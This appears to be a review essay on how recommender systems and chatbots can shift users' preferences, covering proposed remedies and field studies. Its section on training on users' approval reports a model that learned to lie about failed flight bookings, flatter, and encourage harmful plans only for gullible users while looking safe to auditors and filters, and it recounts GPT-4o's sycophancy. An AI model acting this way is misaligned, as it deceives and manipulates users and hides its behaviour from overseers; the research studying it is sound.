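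Many participants who gave consistent answers to repeated questions came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and looked for a shortcut. If so, their earlier answers are a better guide. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the answers alone don't show whether the shift is an improvement. Some training methods give recent answers more weight, which suits people whose views have developed. Others treat inconsistent answers as errors to average out, which suits people who were distracted.

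The repeated questions make it partly possible to tell such people apart without knowing their reasons. Someone who reverses an answer within one session has probably not changed their moral views, so reversals within sessions give a rough estimate of the noise. Any extra reversals between sessions are more likely to reflect real change. The study's main measure of consistency combines both kinds of reversal.

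A third possibility is that some people had no settled preference until somebody asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. In one experiment, people favored a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, though the numbers were equivalent. Asking people what they want can therefore help form their preferences. This is a problem for any objective that relies on a baseline, because researchers can't find out how preferences would have developed without a system unless they question people, and the questioning may change those preferences.

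Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as layered, with passing urges, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity and abstract values all present at once. On this view, Alice may not have changed her mind. She may have wanted both to be healthy and to eat fast food when she gave her first instruction and when she withdrew it, with a different layer prevailing each time. An assistant that recorded only her two requests would mistake this lasting conflict for a change of preference.

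Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices. If Alice said that her doctor had cleared her to eat what she liked, the assistant would have reason to treat her second request as a real change. In the kidney study, though, the researchers asked people only once, at the end of the fifth session, to describe how they decided, so these descriptions can't show whether their reasons had changed along with their answers.

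## Ways to remove or limit the incentive

Even if designers can't decide which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, they can try to remove the system's incentive to change them. Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably do this, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, are rewarded immediately. Other proposals change how designers train or score the system, or give users more control over it.

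Having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them as they are. Suppose a friend takes Lena to the opera and she begins to like it. A feed with no incentive either way would start showing her opera clips. A feed with an incentive to preserve her old tastes would do better by keeping opera away from her, much as the robot in the Overcooked example did better by blocking the player's way to the pot. Most of the remedies are meant to produce the first kind of system, but some produce something closer to the second.

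### Rotating systems among users

An outer loop that compares many copies of a system and duplicates the best can reward copies that make their own data easier to predict. To counter this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which trains several systems at once, each in its own environment, and moves every system to another copy of the environment after each step. A system that gives up some reward now to make its environment easier therefore leaves the benefit to whichever system arrives next.

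In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, suppose one system always cooperates and all the others defect. Without swapping, the cooperator gets 0 per round, because its last move was cooperative, while each defector gets −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator arrives where another system has just defected and gets −1, and the system that takes its old place gets 1/2. The cooperator now has the lowest score, so the outer loop replaces it.

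In both simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level seen in systems without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. The worst result came from populations of ten systems that the outer loop compared after every round. These systems still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Swapping failed in the toy news recommender. With an outer loop, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far users changed, and without one it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the copies of the environment start with the same users but become different over time. One copy may end up with mostly sports fans and another with mostly readers of political news, so what a system learns in one copy may be wrong in the next.

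Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, used the same simulation to test swapping and found a further problem, which is that swapping eventually led users to change more. Users changed less at first, but only because the systems learned more slowly. Training on varied users then made the systems more accurate, and accurate recommendations change these simulated users faster.

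A company could imitate swapping by moving its users between test versions every day, so that no version kept the users it had changed. But the company would then struggle to tell which version had caused a harm that took months to appear.

### Scoring actions as if preferences had taken another course

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the score instead. They call part of the world *subtle* if a reward for it is hard to specify, *manipulable* if deliberate action on it can easily do harm, and *delicate* if it is both. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, because there may be no proper ranking of them for a designer to specify. A share price can also be subtle, since the law may forbid a trading system from trying to move it.

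A path-specific objective leaves out of the score the path through the user's later opinions, which is what makes a control incentive possible. Let *a* be the action that the system is considering, *ā* a default action, π the policy it will follow afterwards, and *Z* the delicate part of the world. The system maximizes the expected value of

*U*(*a*, π, *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>),

where *U* is the total reward and *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub> is the course that *Z* would have taken after the default action. Everything else responds to the action as it really would.

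We can apply the same idea to a whole plan in the polarization example. Four right-wing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones brought 19.9 expected clicks from a strong left user, compared with 12 for left-wing articles throughout. If we score both plans by the user's initial tastes, the first gets only 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.4 = 10.8, while the second still gets 12.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river, and the robot can push them in. The rewards are as follows:

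| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Push | 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary system pushes the person into the river, takes the short way, and gets a total of 10. A path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed gives the short way a value of 0, even after a push, so the system takes the long way and gets 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the next calculation starts with them in the river, and the system takes the short way.

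In this example, the designers could have given the system an 11-point penalty for pushing. The method is for cases in which they can't specify the right penalty. The example also shows a limit of the objective, which removes the system's reason to push someone into the river but doesn't give it a reason to pull anyone out.

A system that holds preferences fixed in its calculation also has no incentive to keep them fixed in reality. Its score for showing Lena a clip is the same whether or not the clip changes her tastes, so preventing the change wouldn't raise the score. Once her tastes have changed, the system uses the new ones in its calculations.

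### Side effects and missing evidence

A system without an incentive to change people may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate part must be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves when influenced from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove.

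A system that aims only at a reader's present interests could still change her views. Suppose the articles she finds most interesting, given her present views, would also make those views more extreme. The system will show her those articles.

The toy news recommender was also unstable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and used path-specific scores in the outer loop. Users' interests changed less than with ordinary scores, and accuracy barely fell. But the interests still changed, because the simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one shows the same topics more often.

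In the same test, the system was free to try to increase users' loyalty, on the assumption that winning loyalty through good service is fine. This is a moral choice that can't be derived from the mathematics. People also keep returning to a service because they feel unable to stop, and a designer who worries about that would have to count loyalty as delicate too.

Calculating the score is also difficult. To score a right-wing article, a designer needs to know how many clicks would follow if the user read it and everything else responded, but the user's opinions developed as if they had read something else. No real user is ever in that position. Once effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone can't reveal this number, so designers need a simulation of the user or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to fill the gap:

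| Method | How preferences develop in the score | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | As they would under a policy the designer trusts | The designer can simulate the user well |
| State baseline | By a rule for how such preferences usually change | The designer knows the usual pattern |
| Fixed state | They stay as they are now | They would change little anyway |

Whichever method the designer uses, the assumed course of preferences must not depend on the action under evaluation, or the incentive returns. In the news simulation, the policy baseline, which used random recommendations as the trusted policy, did slightly better than the other two methods. All three added less than 15 percent to the training time. In a simulation, though, the designers have a perfect model of the user.

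### Dorsey's test as a design rule

On Dorsey's account of prudence, a desire that Faith will have only if she takes the pill gives her no reason to take it. A path-specific objective has the same form, because it gives an action no credit for clicks that depend on desires the action created.

The path-specific objective therefore has the same weakness as the natural-shift objective. If the default is to give Steven no drug, it ranks Drug C and Drug W equally, although only Drug C suits life in Fargo. Likewise, neither objective would penalize a feed for giving its users a craving it couldn't satisfy.

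This matters less for a design rule than for a philosophical theory. Dorsey's principle is supposed to be true of what people have reason to do, so one clear counterexample counts heavily against it. A design rule only has to work better than the alternatives. A company could accept mistakes like the one about Steven in exchange for a feed with no incentive to polarize people, as long as it didn't use the same rule to choose medical treatments.

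### Penalizing unnatural changes

A designer can also penalize a system for changing people's preferences, even when the change is only a side effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a three-step method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

The first way is to train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model predicts each person's next preferences from their history, and an assumed rule turns those preferences into choices. Before anyone deploys a new recommender, the designers use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under it. They compare the predicted changes with changes they consider safe.

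Carroll and colleagues use two standards of safety, the person's initial preferences and what they call natural preference shifts, which are the changes that would occur under a recommender that picked items at random. The penalized system rates the items people choose by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender, and it maximizes the sum of the three ratings.

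They tested this on simulated users who choose more predictably when they have certain preferences, so a system can gain by moving them there. The table shows total ratings, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

| Whose ratings | Myopic system | Long-horizon system | Penalized long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
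| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users would have rated the same items slightly below zero by their original preferences. The penalized system got about 30 percent less engagement but scored far better on the other two ratings, which is not surprising because its designers trained it to raise them. The more useful result is that it got only about 7 percent less engagement than the myopic system.

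The penalized system's items also suited its users' original preferences (6.21) better than the preferences users had when they chose the items (5.28). The penalty therefore seems to make the system serve users' earlier preferences more than it removes the incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues warn that using initial preferences alone would produce a system that acts to keep people from changing, which is partly why they combine the two standards.

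A company would have to work with its own estimates of what users want. When Carroll and colleagues used only the learned model to train and judge systems, the penalized system still scored higher than the unpenalized one. But the unpenalized system's estimated combined score was 7.17, and its true score was 3.36. A company relying on the model would have chosen the right system but greatly underestimated how bad the other one was.

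### What a random feed leaves out

The most questionable part of this method is its standard for natural change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's users with people who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they use random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's own selection of content.

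But a random feed still reflects what is in the catalog. If two-thirds of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, so are about two-thirds of the random recommendations. The simulated users also choose their next preferences partly by which tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Their "natural" development therefore includes adapting to whatever the catalog offers, much as Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes it can't reach.

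The standard can also penalize welcome changes in taste. Suppose Lena rates chess clips at 5 and opera at 1, but after a few good clips she would rate opera at 9. If a random feed would not have changed her tastes, opera scores 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, while chess scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 as long as her tastes stay the same, so the penalized system keeps showing her chess. If a random feed would also have led her to love opera, opera scores 9 + 1 + 9 = 19 and the system shows her opera instead. The choice depends on what a random feed would have done to her tastes, which has little to do with whether opera is good for her.

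Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems, because no list of safe changes is complete. The method can also fail to penalize a harmful system. If someone would have become addicted to gambling without the system, the method treats addiction as his baseline and would penalize a system that steered him away from gambling.

### Asking people how they want to change

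Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that both the penalty and the path-specific objective leave out whether the person welcomes the change. A feed can change what its user wants in a way the user is glad of, and tracing causes won't distinguish this from manipulation.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, like a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. On a view that gives weight to meta-preferences, a system can do wrong by changing people against their wishes or by trapping them in preferences they want to lose.

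Meta-preferences can separate two cases that designers couldn't tell apart from ratings alone. Natural Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, so the system that shows him conspiracy theories doesn't have his support. Diana, tired on the couch, may hate the idea of a workout but still wish she enjoyed exercise, in which case she supports the personal trainer's nudging.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item will change someone should ask before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. A recommender could also show people the tastes it has inferred for them. If it listed a user as a fan of 1970s musicals, she could say that she watched a few for a party, and the system would not treat them as a change of taste.

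They propose these measures without testing them. Asking works only if the system can predict its own effects, which is also the hard part of the earlier remedies. People who see many such questions may start agreeing without reading them. Asking also doesn't help Steven, because he has no meta-preference that favors Drug C.

A more serious problem is that a system might first change people's meta-preferences and then get their consent. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this but don't know how easy it would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since the sight of a fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. If that is right, a system would need longer to change them. But Friedman's example of the woman who wants to be obedient shows that a higher-order preference can result from bad influence and still be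 very stable.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would limit how far a system may move people, whether or not it gains by doing so. At each time *t*, let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under a baseline policy. The system may pursue its usual goal only in ways that satisfy two limits:

- The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*.
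- Δ(*t*) must never exceed a maximum, δ<sub>max</sub>.

The limits also cover the accidental changes that a path-specific objective allows, but they don't remove the incentive. If changing people raises the system's score, the best policy may change them as much as the limits allow.

Suppose political opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and a reader would stay at 0 without the system. Moving her to 0.1 and keeping her there for 100 steps uses 100 × 0.1 = 10 units of the budget. Moving her to 0.5 for 20 steps also uses 10. A slight but lasting change can therefore count as much against the budget as a large, temporary one, which seems reasonable for some preferences but not for others.

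Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump to 0.1 and a gradual drift to 0.1 both pass if δ<sub>max</sub> is 0.1. Limiting speed would require comparing the distance at each step with the distance at the previous step. The formulas also use average preferences. If a feed is equally likely to move the reader to −0.8 or to 0.8, her expected position is still 0, so the formulas do not count the polarization as a change. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would avoid this.

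Someone also has to choose the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open. They point out that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor, who is supposed to change people. They also say a baseline without intervention is not enough when people's existing course includes harms such as addiction or discrimination.

Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with other limits. One, which would help with Bob, forbids a system to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would rule out the conspiracy theories and allow Diana's nudges, as long as somebody can judge what the facts are. Another requires that people, looking back at the end, endorse what happened to them. This has the same defect as the final objective, because a thoroughly converted Bob would endorse his conversion. They have not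 tested any of these limits, and present them as a starting point.

### What users can do themselves

Users can influence a feed by deciding what to click. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide rationally whether to start watching or listening but decide on impulse when to stop. The feed in the model maximizes the time they spend. Someone who wants calm music while she works may also love a distracting singer. If she plays the singer's songs whenever they come up, the feed keeps offering them because they keep her listening longer.

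She can teach the feed otherwise by refusing the singer, but this costs her something now. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her while she works and the singer is worth 8. Refusing once costs 8 points and gains her 2 on each later recommendation. If enough other users want the singer for the feed to favor those songs by default, refusing is worthwhile only when her horizon is longer than

10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

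With a shorter horizon, she gives in every time, and the feed in effect trains her to serve its goal.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose she loses 1 point each time she presses it, and the singer's songs hold her twice as long as calm music. She can then accept the singer half the time and press the button every time, which signals to the feed what she wants without giving up all the enjoyment. The horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that their interests don't change during a session, so the result applies to steering a feed, not to resisting its influence on one's tastes.

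*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models users who resist a recommender's influence. Each user monitors her own opinion and becomes less likely to click whenever it has moved too far from where it started. If regular clicking would keep pushing her past that limit, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. She then escapes the feed's direct influence by giving up its recommendations, although friends who still use it may pass some of that influence on to her.

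Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she values the content. Suppose her opinion starts at 0 and the feed keeps showing her articles at 0.8. Each time she reads one, her new opinion is 40 percent her original opinion, 20 percent her current one and 40 percent the article's. If no friends influence her and she reads everything, her opinion settles at 0.4. If she stops reading, it returns to 0. When each article is worth 1 point, quitting is better for her in the long run only if she gives the content less than about 29 percent of the weight and gives the rest to staying close to her original opinion.

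The return to 0 follows from the model's assumption that people drift back to their original opinions once they stop clicking. Quitting would help less if someone's opinions had changed permanently. The strategy also requires the reader to remember what she used to think and to regard the change as a loss. A reader who now agrees with the articles may think, sometimes correctly, that she has learned something.

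## What is known about preference change in real users

The remedies all assume that AI systems can change what people want. Evidence for this has to come from real people, not simulations, and has to include more than clicks.

Suppose a feed showed Lena 20 chess clips last week and she clicked on 10 of them. This week she clicks on 20. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Chess clips shown this week | Clicks | What Lena would choose without the feed |
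|---|---|---|---|
| The menu changed, perhaps because of a tournament | 40 | 20 | No more chess than before |
| The feed learned that she had always liked chess | 40 | 20 | No more chess than before |
| Her taste changed | 20 | 20 | More chess than before |

Only the last is a preference shift. A higher click rate doesn't prove one, since the feed may just have become better at picking the chess clips she already liked. Good evidence would compare what people in randomly chosen groups want, or what they choose, once the feed has stopped choosing for them.

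Evidence that a system changes people is not yet evidence that it has an incentive to do so, and few studies test both.

### The sleep reminders

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to put down their phones at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that, for about a week, the platform tested the videos by ranking them higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder.

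The campaign backfired. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. Eligible users spent 14.75 percent more time on the app during those hours and 2.18 percent more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system then changed its recommendations. This is the second explanation in Lena's table.

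To test it, they split the number of videos people watched into the number the system recommended and the fraction of those that people watched. Categories popular with people who already watched celebrity videos tended to gain a larger share of the feed. Games gained about 4 percent, for example, while books lost more than 2 percent. The fraction watched rose in almost every category, but the rise didn't follow this pattern. If the reminders had given people a new taste for celebrities, the fraction should have risen most for celebrity videos and similar content. Luo and colleagues suggest that it rose broadly because the system also got better at choosing videos within each category.

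This account is plausible, but some of the evidence fits it loosely. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6 percent, far less than that of games. If the account is right, the changes should also be largest for users who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that order, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the reminders made people like the app as a whole more, although time spent on its live streams, which the feed doesn't select, stayed the same.

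The experiment therefore shows a lasting effect on behavior, but probably not on preferences. It also shows how a system that ranks videos by predicted viewing time can increase viewing time by discovering a taste that users already have, without creating one. A path-specific objective, which removes the reward for changing people's preferences, would not have prevented this. Someone who stays up until three in the morning watching celebrity videos may have always liked them and still wish the system had never detected that taste.

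### Switching a feed on and off

In 2023, researchers could study the feed of the social network X without the company's help because users could choose between two versions. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned version for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

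Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved toward more conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. The switch had no significant effect on which party they supported, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with life.

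Switching off the algorithmic feed made no comparable difference for people who had been using it, and an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had found the same. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off, so the chronological feed still showed them the activists' posts. If so, these results don't prove that feeds have no effect on politics.

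If so, the algorithm's influence lasts partly because it changed what people had to choose from. The study also turned the algorithm on for one group and off for a different group, rather than turning it on and then off for the same people. Most of those who lost it had been using X's default setting, while those who gained it had been using the alternative, so the two groups may have differed in how easily a feed could influence them.

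Still, this is good evidence of an effect on opinions, and a ranking of political priorities is closer to a preference than most opinions are. But it is not evidence of an incentive to change opinions. The algorithm increased engagement and made opinions more conservative, but we can't tell from this whether people used X more because their opinions had changed.

Feeds can also move people in directions their designers choose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, in which five alternative algorithms changed the ranking or content of people's feeds. Four aimed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment found that polarization fell, and it found significant effects on people's positive experiences and on the time they spent. But the researchers chose the goals, so we can't infer from the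 result what a system would learn to do to get clicks.

### What people react to and what they endorse

A feed can serve people badly even if it doesn't change their preferences. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and security. They then measured which values appeared in posts from the accounts those users followed, and which of those posts the algorithm promoted.

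People's own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted (1 means the same ranking of values and −1 the reverse). The correlation with promoted posts was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Only 6.8 percent of reactions were replies, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if every other reaction counted as one like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total. A user who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes would then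 get more of them.

This explanation is untested, and the data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. If it is right, there is an incentive to show people things they object to, which is different from an incentive to change what they value. The study didn't measure whether anyone's values changed.

One could instead ask people what they want to see. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers built feeds from interviews with participants. The participants approved of 56 percent of the posts in these feeds, compared with 50 percent in a baseline feed, and disapproved of 22 percent, compared with 28 percent. The interview-based feeds matched what people endorse modestly better, but the study did not test whether the feeds changed people's tastes or whether a system had an incentive to change them.

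### Wanting an AI companion

The closest test of a created desire comes from two trials of chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of a chatbot that acts as if it wants a relationship with its user. Such a chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and shows an interest in the user's life.

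They controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. By varying how much they added, they made five versions. The coldest, at −1, was formal and avoided any relationship, and the warmest, at +1, sought one intensely. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

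The table compares people who used the warm versions with people who used the cold ones in the main trial. Most of the measures are on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 points |
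| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health | No detectable difference |

People who used the warm versions were therefore more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards, although four weeks of use had not made them measurably less lonely, anxious or depressed. In the second trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later, which suggests that the desire came from repeated use.

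Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, which psychologists also find in addiction. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, while the warm versions became less engaging. People still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones at the end, but the gap had narrowed. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the higher ratings of the cold versions.

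The results also varied from person to person. About 45 percent of participants came to like their chatbot more and to want it more. Another 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles dependence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When people also talked about emotional matters instead of politics, the figure was one in 11.

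Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people are also sad to lose things that are good for them. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The future intentions are self-reported. To test behavior, the study let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 percent did. On average, users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than users of the cold ones.

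Even with these reservations, it is hard to find a better example of a desire that someone created and that brought little benefit to the people who had it. The participants resemble Parfit's addict, who craves an injection that gives him no pleasure, except that they did enjoy their conversations. Their mood was slightly better after talking to a warm chatbot, though this benefit shrank over the month.

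A supporter of the proactive view, on which new satisfied desires are good for people, could reply that questionnaires about loneliness and mood don't measure the satisfaction of desires, and that people have gained something if they now want AI companionship and can have it. But participants may not have been getting what they wanted, since they felt less connected and understood as the weeks went by, especially with the warm versions. If they wanted company in order to feel understood, the chatbot created a desire that it then satisfied less and less.

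The main trial shows an effect on desires, but it doesn't directly show an incentive, because the researchers set the warmth themselves and no system gained by it. However, the warm versions had their largest lead in the first session, so training on ratings of single conversations would favor warmth, and the desire for more would follow as a side effect. That could be an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broad sense, but not a control incentive as Everitt and colleagues define it, since users give the rating before the desire has grown. By contrast, a company that trained its chatbot to bring people back would reward the desire itself.

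Leading models have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 of them, released from 2023 to 2025, and found that scores for relationship-seeking rose by almost a point per year of release on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the trial's model at a steering strength of 0.28. In the trial, the effects on attachment and future intentions peaked at about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less.

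Studies of people who already use AI companions are harder to interpret, because these users may have wanted companionship before they found a chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 of them and had 110 talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their impressions of it moved closer to their impressions of their own companions. This suggests that people can quickly transfer an attachment to a new chatbot. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it can't show whether a chatbot created the attachment, and it didn't examine what any system was trained to gain.

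### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the incentive itself, using simulated users. They started with a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

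Within a few rounds, the model had learned to do harmful things for approval. It told users it had booked their flights when the booking had failed, encouraged people who wanted to take drugs, and agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans. Their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained model often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and offensive language. Adding safety examples to the training helped only a little, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes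 led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users who wanted drugs did so before the conversation began, and the model gave them the answers they hoped for, so most of this is not preference change. The closest case to creating a desire came in conversations with users who were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated its later replies higher. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because they had arranged for the harmful choice to go well. The experiment shows that training on approval can reward manipulation, but it included no real users, so it cannot show an effect on them.

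A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

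The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company also said that users' feedback can favor agreeable replies.

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI based its decision on those users' reactions, and later called the decision wrong. The A/B test was in effect an outer loop that rewarded whatever made people approve.

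This is the best evidence that an incentive of this kind has operated in a widely used product, although OpenAI didn't isolate the ratings' effect. It isn't evidence that the update changed what anyone wanted, because flattery can raise a score by exploiting a taste for praise that people already have.

### Covert and open persuasion

Most experiments in which chatbots change people's minds measure opinions, not desires. A shopper who turns against a tariff because she now expects it to raise prices may still want the same thing as before, affordable groceries. Opinions about a policy usually combine beliefs about its effects with preferences about what should happen, and a single survey question can't separate the two.

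The longest of these experiments is somewhat reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was meant to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

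Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into conversations that a chatbot can't force anyone to have.

The gap between 1 point and 21 is more likely due to how much argument people received than to whether they knew about the persuasion. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and few people often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy questions in which telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on every question.

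The effect of an open conversation may also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but the effect was only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate as the AI effect in this study, about 3 points would remain.

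Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something closer to a desire. People had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably affected a new decision about donating. The conversation may have led people to give once without leaving them more eager to give.

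These experiments measure the chatbots' effects on people, not the chatbots' incentives, because the researchers told the chatbots what to argue for. They also don't contradict the trials of AI companions. The covert chatbot occasionally argued about a policy on which people already had a view, whereas the warm chatbots talked to people almost every day in a way that made some of them want more AI companionship, without arguing that they should want it. We therefore can't infer much about how habit and attachment change desires from evidence that covert argument is weak.

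One persuasion experiment also bears on incentives. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose chatbot argued against it.

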